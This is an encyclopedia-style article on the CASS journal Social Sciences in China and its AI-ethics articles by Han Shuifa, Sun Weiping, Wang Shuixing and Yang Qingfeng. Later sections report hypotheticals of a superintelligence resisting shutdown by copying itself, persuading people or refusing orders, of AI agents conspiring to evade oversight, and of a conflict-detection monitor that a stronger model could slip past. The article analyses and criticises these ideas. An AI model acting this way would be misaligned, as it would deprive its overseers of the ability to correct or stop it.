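# The journal Social Sciences in China (Zhongguo Shehui Kexue) and its articles on AI ethics

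## The journal and its articles on AI

*Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* (中国社会科学, "Social Sciences in China") is a monthly academic journal that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) founded in 1980. It covers philosophy, Marxist theory, history and literature as well as economics, law, sociology and international relations. Since at least 2019, it has occasionally published long articles on artificial intelligence (AI). These focus much more on how the technology affects people and society than on how it works.

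### The academy and its press

CASS is a ministry-level state research body under the State Council, China's cabinet. The government created it in May 1977 by splitting off the Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences, which dated from 1955, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. South-South Galaxy's short profile, *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*, lists six academic divisions (one of them for Marxist studies), 41 research institutes and 173 "nonphysical" research centers, and calls the academy a national think tank. CASS therefore both produces scholarship and advises the government, and the journal is part of its scholarly work.

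The Social Sciences in China Press, a publishing house directly under CASS that dates from 1979, handles the journal's day-to-day work. Its *2025 Budget* lists nine journals, two newspapers and one website (Social Sciences in China Press, 2025). The press planned for about 167 million yuan in 2025. A little over half of that was central government money, 12.9% less than the press had spent from the same source in 2024. Most of the rest falls under a heading that includes circulation income, bank interest and proceeds from housing sales. The budget covers all the press's titles together and has no separate line for the journal.

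The press divides its editors into departments for Marxist theory, literature, philosophy, history, economics and sociology, law and journalism, and international relations. No department is for technology. An essay on AI and human nature would presumably go to the philosophy editors and one on algorithms and the law to the law editors, which helps explain why the journal's writing on AI is scattered and hard to list.

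### Editions

The Chinese journal came out every two months until 2012 and has been monthly since, so the issue number now matches the month. An English edition started in the same year as the Chinese one; the library record for Social Science Pub. House of China's *Social sciences in China* (1980) dates its first volume to March. The English edition is a quarterly, with issues in February, May, August and November, according to the Social Sciences in China page. The press publishes it with the British firm Taylor & Francis, under the Routledge imprint.

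According to its *Journal overview*, Social Sciences in China was the first English-language social science journal from the Chinese mainland, and its articles are either translations from the Chinese journal or pieces that the editors solicited for special issues. Readers who know only the English edition therefore see a selection of the Chinese journal's articles. The English edition also covers many subjects besides AI. NCPSSD's record of it, from China's national documentation center for the social sciences, shows that the second issue of 2026 opens with Marx's theory of the state, followed by "one country, two systems", the mind-brain problem in neuroscience, and a themed section on Chinese modernization. Since 2022 the press has also published a selection from the previous year's journal in traditional characters for readers in Hong Kong.

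### How an article gets in

Under the Social Sciences in China Press's *Notice to Contributors* (2021), in force since 1 January 2021, authors register on the press's website, upload the manuscript and choose a title and a discipline. Research articles should be 12,000 to 20,000 Chinese characters long, though good ones may be longer. Review is double-blind, so the author and the reviewer do not learn each other's identity. The process normally takes three months, and authors who have heard nothing by then may submit elsewhere. The press charges no fees and pays its authors. It also warns that it has hired no commercial agency to collect manuscripts, presumably because some brokers offer places in well-known journals for money.

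The notice doesn't specify the number of reviewers or a rule for when reviewers and editors disagree. For the English edition and several sister journals, the press's budget sets a target of three rounds of editorial review and three of proofreading for every printed manuscript. The press also assigns each article a responsible editor, the staff member who sees it through to print.

Unless the author objects, a manuscript submitted in Chinese may be used by either the journal or *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue Neibu Wengao* ("internal manuscripts"), which the budget describes as an internal reference publication of the think-tank kind. Outsiders see only the manuscripts that the editors put in the journal. They will not find the others through footnotes, because the revised citation rules of the Social Sciences in China Press (2026) bar authors from citing internal publications. The same rules limit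 authors to three citations of their own work. Quotations from national leaders must come from print sources.

In the journal's *Author's Pledge*, authors also promise that the main ideas of the article have not appeared anywhere before, including on websites, and agree to tell the editors before giving interviews about it. If an author breaks the pledge, the editors can withdraw the article, name the author publicly and keep his or her work out of all the press's journals and newspapers for ten years. Because of the rule on prior publication, an argument about AI in the journal should be appearing there for the first time, even if its author has written on related matters before.

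Besides full research articles, the journal publishes shorter pieces, some of them in groups. An undated sheet of format rules from the press provides for themed groups of three to five articles of 8,000 to 10,000 characters each, and written symposia (*bitan*) of three to five pieces of 5,000 to 6,000 characters each. Discussion pieces are shorter still. The editors probably invite the groups, so these are better evidence of what the editors wanted to discuss than a single article that came through the submission system. Length is a rough guide to whether a piece was part of a group or submitted on its own.

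### What publication is worth

An article in *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* counts toward a Chinese academic's career. Many leading universities evaluate and promote staff using the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a database that Nanjing University developed with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Lecturers and associate professors need articles in CSSCI journals to advance. *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* is one of these journals, but inclusion alone is not a great distinction, since Nanjing University's *CSSCI Source Journals (2019–2020)* has 568 titles.

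The CSSCI also lists political journals alongside scholarly ones. Under Marxist theory it includes *Qiushi*, which the Central Committee of the Communist Party sponsors, and *Hongqi Wengao*, from the same publishing house. Both are party journals, which publish the Party's views. *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* is backed by an academy and peer-reviewed, but authors get the same CSSCI credit for publishing in any of the three.

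The AMI evaluation system placed the journal in the top tier in its 2022 report on humanities and social science journals. The institute that runs AMI is part of CASS, so the academy was grading its own flagship journal, and the result deserves some discount. Peking University's guide to core journals, which CASS does not control, also includes it. The press advertises the journal as representing the highest level of research in the country, and its reputation among Chinese academics is not far below that. It is about the most prestigious general journal in China where a philosopher can publish an article on AI.

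### The journal, the newspaper and the website

Two other outlets of the press have the journal's name plus one character. *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue Bao* (*bao* means newspaper) is a newspaper on theory and scholarship, and Zhongguo Shehui Kexue Wang (*wang* means net) is a website at cssn.cn. The three names are even easier to confuse in English, and people often mistake a newspaper column or web commentary on AI for an article in the journal.

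For 2025 the press set a target of at least 15,000 articles and at least 50 million visits for its public and internal websites, while the journal publishes twelve issues a year. The newspaper and the website each have their own editing center, separate from the departments that handle the disciplines. The contributors' notice, which promises double-blind review, invites manuscripts for the journal, the internal title and the English edition, but not for the newspaper or the website.

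Genuine journal articles also appear on the website, which makes the confusion worse. Under the pledge, the editors may pass an article on to the website and to outside databases, and the press's other periodicals, including the newspaper, have priority in reusing it. In November 2025, for example, the journal printed *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* by Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. The website posted the Chinese text on 4 January 2026, without the footnotes. A line under the title gives the journal as the source, with the year, issue and page numbers, and the responsible editor's name appears at the end.

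If a web article has no source line, or its source line names the newspaper, there is no reason to assume that the journal's reviewers saw it. Readers can also check for duplicates, because an article may appear in the journal, then on the website and later in the English edition. Such repeat publication is not evidence that separate editors reached the same view of AI.

### The articles on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can do. Superintelligence is machine intelligence that surpasses humans in all areas. Narrow AI, the usual contrast to both, does one kind of task well. Yang defines AGI and superintelligence in much the same way, but he adds to AGI the ability to generalize from one field to another, and he gives innovation and decision-making as examples of areas where superintelligence would surpass humans. He also notes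 that the terms are disputed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for instance, finds AGI a vague notion, while others consider it the field's ultimate goal.

| Issue | Author | Post | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no. 6 | Han Shuifa | Professor of philosophy, Peking University | *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | What becomes of humanism once an AI may set its own goals and act on them |
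| 2025, no. 11, pp. 149–164 | Yang Qingfeng | Professor, Institute of Technology Ethics and Human Future, Fudan University | *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* | Whether narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages of one unbroken development |

This table is probably missing many articles, because it lists only those whose author, title and issue are certain. The 76 monthly issues between the two entries are not evidence that the journal published nothing on AI in that time. Articles on law and government are the most likely to be missing, since both entries come from philosophy. Because the table is incomplete, it cannot show how often the journal publishes on AI or whether its coverage has grown.

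Both authors hold university chairs, and neither lists CASS as his employer. CASS owns the journal, but in at least these two cases the journal published work by outsiders.

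## Whether AI develops or alienates human beings

Chinese philosophers disagree about whether AI makes people freer and more capable or puts them under the power of something they have made. The journal published a long article on each side. In June 2019 Han Shuifa argued that AI, gene editing and implants are changing human beings themselves, and that people should guide the change instead of resisting it. In December 2020 Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, warned of a "new alienation". Wang Shuixing replied to Sun in another periodical, *Makesizhuyi Yanjiu* ("Marxism Research"), arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (2022) that AI demonstrates human powers and that the harm comes from capitalism.

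### Han's case for guided evolution

Han uses the term *ren de xingzhi*, roughly "the properties of the human being", instead of *renxing*, the ordinary Chinese word for human nature, because he wants to include bodies and intellects as well as psychology and social life. He says that earlier humanists took for granted a human body unchanged since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and that gene editing and implants end this constancy. AI changes people less directly, by lowering the standing of human intellect relative to other kinds. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone and surpassed the best human players.

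A bigger change would come with what Han calls an artificial agent (*rengong ziweizhe*), an AI that sets its own goals and acts on them. He rejects the usual Chinese translation of "agent", *daili*, which suggests a proxy. In 2019 he reported the mainstream opinion that no artificial agent would appear in the foreseeable future. If one did, humans would become one kind of rational being among several.

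Han argues against refusing such changes by imagining that early *Homo sapiens* raised today's objections to the changes ahead of them. They might have objected that cooked food would enlarge their brains and lengthen their lives, but make some of them much cleverer than the rest and so increase inequality. Building houses would destroy their existing culture. Clothes would insult the naked body and give their wearers an unfair ability to survive in cold places. If these early humans had blocked all this, there would be no civilization. Anyone who is proud of civilization, including a traditionalist who prefers the ancient kind, has therefore already approved of people going beyond what they were.

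This argument works against a blanket refusal of change, but it gives much less support to any particular change, because we know how cooking turned out and don't know how gene editing will. Han concedes that the present change is larger, since it reaches human biology. His own premises make the difference larger still, because he says that the earliest people of this kind were anatomically identical to people today, in which case cooking and shelter can't have changed the body very much. An artificial agent would also set goals of its own, which a fire or a house couldn't do.

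Han argues mainly against two German philosophers. One of them, Hans Jonas, opposed any biotechnology on humans that went beyond preventing hereditary disease, because it would make humans the makers of humans. Han answers that genetic engineering only alters some features of an existing organism and has so far served existing people. He thinks Jonas treated the image of man current in Jonas's own time as fixed.

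Jürgen Habermas objected to letting parents choose their children's genes and to preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which tests embryos before one is placed in the womb. He argued that a child selected by somebody else loses a precondition for seeing itself as an autonomous agent, and that nothing can undo the selection. Han replies that Habermas treats present society as permanent. Human dignity developed over time, Han argues, so holding people to their present state belittles them. That is a good answer to Jonas, but it misses most of Habermas's point, which is about who decides. Even if human nature may well be open to change, it may still be wrong for one person to settle another's irreversibly.

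Han is less optimistic about brain-computer interfaces, devices that would pass information directly between the brain and a machine. When he wrote, those linked to AI were still limited to research and animal experiments. He expects that people could add memory by plugging in a chip and gain abilities such as calculation without training. Manufacturers could customize parts of the intellect and upgrade them later, but they could also leave a back door that lets someone else control the brain.

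The effect on personal identity troubles Han most. He says that, from a person's own point of view, memory is the only basis for being the same person over time. If a device can strengthen memories, it can also replace them. One body could then have several identities in turn if its memories were swapped, and several bodies could share one identity if they had the same memories. Courts and moral codes assume a free will that belongs to one natural individual with one identity. Han sees no way for existing theories of free will to account for an altered person, whose acts might be due to the alterations.

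He says that autonomy will remain the basic characteristic of humans and that their own choices are the core of future humanism. But if implants make it unclear who is making a choice, it is also unclear who would be guiding human evolution, and he does not resolve this difficulty.

Han's answer to inequality is to widen access. He admits that nobody knows where workers displaced by AI will go, and that expensive enhancements could make the strong stronger and the weak weaker. But he says tools have produced inequality since the first primitive ones, and people never stopped inventing for that reason. He argues that everyone should be able to use equally good technology and that society will need new principles of justice, which he does not spell out. Wider access is a better answer for implants than for jobs. A health service could in principle offer everybody the same implant, but a translator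 who has lost her work to AI does not get it back by having access to the same AI.

### Whether people keep up with the AI they build

Han's optimism depends on his objection to the pessimists, who he says imagine an ever weaker human intellect building ever stronger AI until the AI rules or destroys its makers. He argues that every advance in AI so far has come from human creative work, so human abilities must have been growing too. If people stopped developing today, he says, AI would stay at today's level forever and would threaten nobody.

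The first half was doubtful even in 2019. People can build a machine that surpasses them without getting better at what it does. The programmers of AlphaGo Zero, for example, did not become Go champions. They presumably became better at building such programs, which Han would count as human development, but they are a small group of specialists and he is talking about humanity as a whole.

The second half assumes that people go on doing the research. At Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, Claude already does part of the work. It writes 80% of the company's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% according to The Decoder. Deciding what to try next is a different task, and The Next Web also describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher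 at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Part of Han's position still holds. He says the firmest ground humans have is that they decide the direction of AI and have the last word on its design, and a model can write code and pick next steps without taking those decisions from them. But AI would no longer stand still if human ability did, because some of the next improvement would come from Claude. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. AI's progress would then no longer depend on human development.

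Han notes that an artificial agent able to copy itself could also rewrite its program and throw out any moral rules that humans had put there. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving itself, and Han answers that human evolution is just as unstoppable. He expects an artificial agent to speed up that evolution by competing with people, as he thinks older tools did.

For that to help, people would have to change about as fast as AI does. Biological evolution is far too slow, and Han cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who compares it to a glacier. Han says that where humans fall behind AI, they can catch up only through technologies such as gene editing and implants. Keeping up therefore requires technologies that he thinks may dissolve personal identity, and enough money to pay for them.

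### Marx's alienation and Sun's

Alienation, in Karl Marx's sense, occurs when something people make or do becomes a foreign power over them. A weaver in a nineteenth-century cotton mill, for example, makes cloth that belongs to the mill owner, who can spend the profit on better looms and then employ fewer weavers. The loom sets her pace. Weaving could exercise her skill and imagination, but she does it only to earn a living. The other people in the mill are her boss or her rivals for a job.

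These correspond to the four aspects of alienated labor in Marx's manuscripts of 1844, which *"Life Alienation" or "Labor Alienation"?* (Wang and Wang) lists as alienation from the product, from the process of work, from human "species-being" and from other people. Species-being is Marx's term for the free, creative activity that he thought distinguished humans from animals. *The Capitalization of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labor* (Xiao Feng, 2022) quotes a passage from *Capital* in which Marx returned to the subject. He wrote that under capitalism the conditions of labor use the worker instead of the worker using them, and that machinery turned this reversal into a technical fact.

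Sun applies the idea to AI. This account follows the English version of his argument, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022), which appeared in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*, not in the English edition of *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue*. The paper has the same title as the Chinese article of 2020 and is probably a translation or revision of it, but the publisher's record does not list it as either. It may differ in detail from what *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* printed.

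Sun argues that AI, a human product, is becoming an external, alien force. Because intelligent technology is now the technical basis of the whole society, it dominates people openly or covertly, and they become "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed system. It also takes their work. The people he calls the "digital poor" lose the opportunities and sense of worth that labor provides and are excluded from the global economy, which leaves their lives empty and absurd. Intelligent robots also blur the line between humans and machines, which unsettles the human position as a conscious agent.

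Sun's discussion of the digital poor is the most original part of his argument. A cotton mill owner exploits weavers but also needs them, so they can strike. The digital poor lack this power because nobody needs them. Their problem is exclusion, which the classic account of exploited labor does not describe well, so Sun has a reason to call this alienation new. His reference to slaves is harder to assess because he describes the risk as "existing or imminent", which covers both harm that has already happened and harm that may be coming.

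Sun proposes broad remedies, asking philosophers to revise the theory of alienation for an age of intelligent machines and society to work toward an ideal order in which humans and machines evolve and grow together. The goal is Marx's free and all-round development of the person. Sun's remedies also include the evolution of human beings themselves. This brings him close to Han, although Sun starts from a danger to human powers rather than from Han's confidence in them.

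### Wang's "new confirmation"

Wang says little about Sun in particular. He lists the new alienation among "doomsday" ideas, along with the end of humanity, mass unemployment and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's "useless class". Wang calls it an episode in the forward movement of history, and suggests that Chinese scholars who follow Western talk of this kind lack confidence and originality. Most of the article makes a positive case for AI, based on Marx's view that people prove what they are through what they produce, by which a machine that can do the work of millions is evidence of human power.

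Marx located the human essence partly in labor and social relations, and Wang argues that AI enriches both. AI takes over dull and exhausting tasks and leaves people the work that needs intuition, taste, feeling and imagination. Work can then become something people want to do for its own sake. Smartphones and networks connect people once separated by distance, so more of what one person learns becomes common knowledge. Wang also sees room for "smart democracy", citing a 2021 article in the journal by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang.

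Wang argues that the social system determines what happens to workers whom AI replaces. They become superfluous if capital controls the machines, but if society controls them, everyone gains time for science, art and education. Wang therefore concludes that AI will end wage labor and the capitalist class, and that humanity will survive. Xiao Feng supports the historical part of this argument in *What the View of Machines in Capital Suggests for Understanding AI Applications*, arguing that Marx's target was the capitalist use of machines and that today's fear of AI resembles the earlier fear of machinery.

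Wang argues that alienation will last through the whole transition to communism, and that only a change in the social system, not AI by itself, can remove it. This makes the position more believable but also hard to test, because an alienated worker in present-day China is not a counterexample while the transition is still under way.

The weakest part of Wang's argument is the assumption that creative work will stay human. Wang approvingly quotes the claim that AI creates nothing new and only carries out what people already know how to do. But in Anthropic's experiment, Claude chose the next step at a difficult point in research, which does not fit that description.

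Wang's confidence also has a doctrinal basis. Wang (2021), in *Reflections on AI from Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, wrote that accepting that AI could completely replace human labor would mean denying Marx's theory that only human labor creates value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. This shows that the theory requires a limit on AI, not that anyone has observed one. Wang's argument also depends on the tool view, rejected by Yang, that AI is and will remain an instrument of human purposes.

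### Technology or ownership

Sun and Wang both condemn capitalist ownership, so they are closer than their titles suggest. In another article, *On Consumption Alienation in the Age of Digital Capitalism*, Sun blames private ownership for distorting what people buy and want, and calls for its abolition. But he wants to get rid of the "logic of technology" as well as the "logic of capital", and the abstract of his new alienation article mentions neither capital nor ownership. Wang allows that technology itself may cause a few of the risks, but holds that people cause the great majority. The two disagree about how much alienation would remain if society owned the machines.

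Sun's diagnosis is compatible with Wang's explanation. Xiao, who works at Sun's university, describes four new kinds of alienated labor, including work under constant digital surveillance and the unpaid labor people perform as consumers of digital media. He attributes all four to the capitalist use of technology and expects socialist use to remove them. Evidence that AI makes people's work worse would therefore support Sun's description, but it wouldn't establish whether the cause is technology or ownership.

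Interviews with platform workers can leave it unclear whether a complaint is about the algorithm or the company, because the workers deal with both at the same time. Ping Sun, whose team interviewed such workers, writes in Positions Politics that one question kept coming up: "Who would want to do this job if not for survival?" None of them had real difficulty making ends meet, yet almost all felt very poor. That sounds a good deal like alienation from the process of work, but the complaint could be about either the algorithm or the company.

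Chinese authors do not treat China as free of alienation, though its ownership system might be expected to make a difference. In *The Limits and Validity of Labor Emancipation in the Age of AI*, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) say that AI reduces the room for human labor and produces new alienated labor. They expect China's socialist system to overcome this through people-centered policy and state-led mobilization of research. In *The Justice Demands, Alienation Risks, and Prevention*, Yan also sees a risk of alienation in digital labor, and proposes a platform on which government, labor, technology and capital would cooperate. Both remedies are only proposals, not evidence that Chinese institutions already reduce alienation. Yan's also keeps a role for capital, as one would expect in a socialist market economy. A Chinese workplace is therefore not automatically an example of what Wang means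 by socialist use.

A better test would compare workplaces in China that use similar AI systems but have different owners, such as private and publicly owned delivery platforms or car factories. Researchers could record who sets the pace of work, whether workers can overrule the system, how closely it monitors them, and whether time saved by AI leads to shorter hours or dismissals. If workers under public ownership had clearly more control and more free time, that would favor Wang. If the working day was much the same under both kinds of owner, Sun's separate "logic of technology" would look more plausible, although Wang could still say that a public firm competing in a market has to behave like a private one.

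## Superintelligence as a break with tools

Yang Qingfeng rejects the tool view that Wang Shuixing relies on because he thinks a superintelligence would be a new kind of agent, which people would have to deal with as an "other" instead of operating. At the end of his 2025 article, he calls it philosophical speculation about future possibilities and says its purpose is to show why a future that looks distant or even fictional matters to philosophy now. He discusses what superintelligence would mean but gives no evidence that it is near.

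### The continuum theory and the tool view

Yang uses the term "continuum theory" for the idea that AI develops in one unbroken line. The theory has four parts. The types of AI follow one another, from narrow to general to super. The level of intelligence rises steadily as machines imitate people, match them and then surpass them. Developers reach AGI by climbing a ladder, with the programmable computer as the first rung, machine learning as the third, deep learning as the fourth and models trained to follow instructions as the sixth. Superintelligence is the final stage. Yang considers this a narrative that people have imposed on a messier history.

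The tool view makes the narrative plausible because a tool can keep improving without becoming something else. Yang finds four versions of this view: AI as a tool without intelligence, like a hammer; as an assistant that helps people decide and act; as a way to strengthen human memory and reasoning; and as a tool powerful enough to affect civilization. AI is more capable in each version than in the last, but people remain in charge in all four.

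Fei-Fei Li calls AI an auxiliary tool. Yang replies that Li is describing what AI ought to be, which doesn't settle what it is. This is a fair point, because a hospital can tell its doctors to treat an AI's diagnosis as advice, and they may still follow it every time.

Liu Fangxi, a researcher at CASS, offers a better defense of the tool view. In *Automatic Social Mechanical Brain* (2025), Liu argues that machine intelligence is still human intelligence, of the social kind that people also store in writing, but that the computer produces it automatically. Liu thinks AI is a social power and that anyone who takes it for a non-human force is mistaken. This is a claim about what AI is, so Yang's reply to Li doesn't answer it.

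### Three ruptures

Yang compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. He calls the cracks ruptures and describes a technological, a philosophical and an ontological one.

The technological rupture is the change from tool to agent. Yang's main example is Robotic Transformer 2 (RT-2), a robot-control model that Google DeepMind trained on recordings of robot movements and internet-scale tasks such as answering questions about pictures. The robot could then handle unfamiliar objects and follow commands that were not in its robot training, such as putting something on a particular number or icon. When the model reasoned step by step, it could also work out which object would serve as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjecthood in this, and a possible route to machine consciousness.

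This reads too much into the example. RT-2 chose the means, but a person had given it the task. Han's artificial agent, which sets its own goals, would be a much clearer break with tools. Consciousness is a further step, because a robot could pick a good substitute for a hammer without experiencing anything.

The philosophical break is that AI becomes a knower. Human knowledge depends partly on memory. In Yang's view, a large model has only storage and encoding, not real memory, yet it produces new knowledge for researchers as well as hallucinations (false statements that sound convincing). Its experience is human at first because it comes from human data. A machine that learned directly from its surroundings, or from other species, could acquire knowledge beyond any human's bodily experience.

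This is Yang's best answer to Liu. Intelligence learned from human writing may well be social and human, but it would be odd to say the same of a machine that had learned mainly from its own contact with the world. But a seismograph registers tremors that nobody can feel, and we don't say it knows anything, so Yang would have to show that the machine understands what it registers.

With the ontological rupture, AI changes from a question about knowledge to one about human survival. Yang cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that agents able to learn from the physical environment could become a digital form of life and cause human extinction.

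A gradual technical path could lead to any of these ruptures. Water warms gradually before it boils, and Yang himself mentions bubbles bursting in boiling water. ShanghaiTech's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a discussion note based on DeepMind research, describes the likely path as a series of advances driven by AI itself and slowed by shortages of data and energy, rather than a single "intelligence explosion". This is compatible with Yang's argument, since many small improvements could produce a machine that sets its own goals.

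But in that case the continuum theory could be right about the technology and wrong only about its significance. Yang also sometimes adopts the theory himself. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), he writes "from a continuous theory perspective" and treats superintelligence as AI's future stage.

A bigger difficulty is deciding at what point AI stops being a tool. *Reassurance and Amplification* (2026), by Yang and his Fudan colleague Li Kaiyang, defines a rupture as the crossing of thresholds beyond which a difference in kind can no longer be described as growth in quantity. It gives examples, such as an agent that creates its own subgoals during a task, but no measure of when a system has crossed over. Wei Yidong (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, proposes a kind of AI between mindless machines and conscious ones that has something like a mind.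 If AI stayed in that condition for decades, there might be no moment at which the view of AI as a tool stopped being true.

### From an upgrade to a leap of existence

Yang takes the phrase "upgrade of existence" from two other philosophers, Zhao Tingyang and Wang Tian'en. For Zhao, an upgrade occurs when a new technology or institution opens up new possible lives and defines a new possible world, as writing presumably did. Zhao expects superintelligence to cause such an upgrade, and Wang Tian'en makes the same idea central to an account of AI.

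Yang accepts the phrase for AI in general but thinks it fails for superintelligence. An upgrade suggests a better version of the same thing, and Zhao and Wang Tian'en use the phrase in a positive sense, whereas superintelligence might end human existence. Yang therefore prefers "leap of existence", modeled on the leap of faith he finds in *Fear and Trembling*, Søren Kierkegaard's book about Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son at God's command. Yang says that people trust today's AI conditionally but can perhaps only trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

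Yang compares superintelligence to the god who suddenly appears in a Greek play and resolves a hopeless plot, and says it might solve problems of human existence that reason cannot. People couldn't check such a solution if they didn't understand it.

Even so, being unable to check a decision is a reason to set conditions beforehand. A patient under anesthetic can't supervise the surgeon, but her trust is still conditional, because she chose the hospital, the surgeon has a license, and her family can sue.

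The comparison also leaves out that Abraham trusted God because he had a relationship with God and believed God was good. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger, whose criticism of "techno-religion" appears in the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), objects that AI offers no possibility of a personal relationship with the divine. The only trait Yang's superintelligence is sure to share with God is superior ability, which alone is no reason to expect kindness. Hermitary's *Abraham (Faith III)* explains that the person who makes Kierkegaard's leap has no assurance of reaching the other side. An individual may accept that risk for himself, but Yang's leap would commit everybody. Yang's "perhaps" is an important qualification. Unconditional trust fairly describes what people would be left with after losing control, but that makes it a surrender, and he gives no good reason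 to choose it.

### Facing shutdown

Yang uses the example of shutdown to distinguish a superintelligence from a tool. People can throw away a tool without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligence might react to learning that they meant to turn it off. In Yang's account, it might freeze in fear and wait for the end, copy itself to survive, or try to talk people out of their decision.

Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, proposes that a superintelligence take "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and shut itself down when humans tell it to. In the journal, he compares this shutdown to human self-sacrifice. He distinguishes his proposal from "human-centered" AI, which people organize around human reason, dignity or autonomy, because the superintelligence itself would hold humans as its highest end.

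The proposal describes good behavior without explaining how to produce it. In the same paper, Yang objects that superalignment, the attempt to align systems smarter than people, faces the paradox of the weak defeating the strong. His own principle has the same problem, because people would have to install it in something stronger than themselves and keep it there.

Valuing humans also does not guarantee obedience. A superintelligence that ran a country's hospitals might refuse an order to shut down because it calculated that doing so would kill thousands of patients. To prevent this, Yang would need to add a rule that a human order outweighs the machine's own judgment of what is good for humans.

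That rule would bring back much of the tool view, since any owner of a tool would want a machine that turns itself off on request. If superintelligence is a subject, the principle of treating others as ends may protect it too, because Immanuel Kant, the principle's best-known defender, applied it to all rational beings. The rule would also require self-sacrifice, which is admirable in people partly because nobody is entitled to demand it.

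### What would enforce the contract

Yang also proposes an "intelligent contract" under which humans and superintelligence would secure each other's upgrade of existence. His reasons are that humans and machines do not essentially harm each other and that both develop better by interacting. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the same article's warning that superintelligence could bring human extinction and a "reset" of civilization.

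Both are reasons for wanting a contract, but neither explains why the stronger party would keep it. Human contracts usually rely on courts, and no court could compel a superintelligence that people can't control. An agreement can also hold without a court if each side would lose by breaking it. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, the Xiamen philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use game theory and evolutionary theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony. Such an agreement would last only while the machine needed something from people. Yang's superintelligence designs its own successors and surpasses humans in every field, so it's hard to say what it would need from them.

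It is also unclear who would sign. Yang thinks superintelligence may take the form of a group, and he cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear that several agents could conspire to evade human oversight. A promise by one of them might not bind the rest.

### The Fudan reports of 2026

Yang and a team based at Fudan developed the contract for the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the three ruptures and use them to criticize ordinary risk assessment, which identifies, quantifies and then manages risks. In the Chinese version, they concede that the continuum theory summarizes AI's development so far in general terms, but say that it misses the break superintelligence would bring.

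They also change what superintelligence means. In the journal, Yang defined it by its superiority to human intelligence, but the team now describes it as having first-person experience, a tendency to preserve itself and the ability to act on its own. Anything with these traits is obviously more than a tool, so much of what the argument about ruptures was supposed to prove is already true by definition. The new definition also excludes a machine that outperforms people at everything but experiences nothing, which could be just as dangerous.

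The most detailed real case that Yang and colleagues discuss involves Google's chatbot Gemini, not a superintelligence. A 36-year-old American became emotionally attached to the chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father sued Google. Yang and colleagues take the case to show that AI can reshape a person's feelings and judgment in ways that risk probabilities don't capture. But they describe the chatbot as lacking consciousness and moral agency, so their account implies that an AI can cause grave harm without being a subject.

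The contract becomes a "positive" one. States make negative contracts because of scarcity and danger, and may leave once they grow strong enough. A positive contract aims at a good life, which the Chinese version says people would achieve with the help of "intelligent tools". That wording is odd in an argument against the tool view. The better aim also doesn't remove the temptation to leave.

The largest addition is a procedure for ethical conflicts. An AI that meets a conflict it cannot resolve must suspend its decision and refer the matter to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. To detect such conflicts, Yang and colleagues compare the AI with a reference model as both predict a text token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Each model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next,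 so a surprising token means a high loss. The "friction" is the running total of the differences:

friction = sum over all tokens of (loss of the current model − loss of the reference model)

In their sample program, the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 0.5. A second system then labels contradictory orders, such as entering a home to save a life and staying out to protect privacy, as "both" true and false. This label keeps the contradiction from implying every other statement, as it would in classical logic. A small language model generates an explanation of the conflict for the committee, whose ruling goes back into the system as a new axiom.

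The friction score measures poor prediction, which is a weak guide to moral conflict because unusual spelling could raise the score and a familiar kind of cruelty might not. The score is also a running total, so a model that did only 0.001 worse per token than the reference would set off the alarm after about 500 tokens of harmless text. A superintelligence that predicted better than the reference would push the total below zero and might never set off the alarm. The team calls the reference "ideal", but nobody has an ideal model to check a superintelligence against. Yang and colleagues aim to catch over 90% of conflicts and explain over 95% of them clearly enough for the committee, but they report no trial.

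They are also undecided about who rules. They promise humans the ultimate decision, yet when the parties revise the contract, each ASI gets one vote, the same as a person who refuses all AI enhancement. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which an ASI would have no reason to obey because human force is "far inferior". But humans too weak to impose their will would also be too weak to defend their equal votes. Equal votes may not protect humans either, because an ASI that copied itself, as in Yang's shutdown example, could outvote humanity if each copy had a vote.

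Yang and colleagues also want citizens to have a contractual right to blame AI systems and hold their owners, developers and operators accountable. This part of the plan is easier to enforce because courts can act against companies. It could work while companies still control their systems, but the contract would then be mostly between people.

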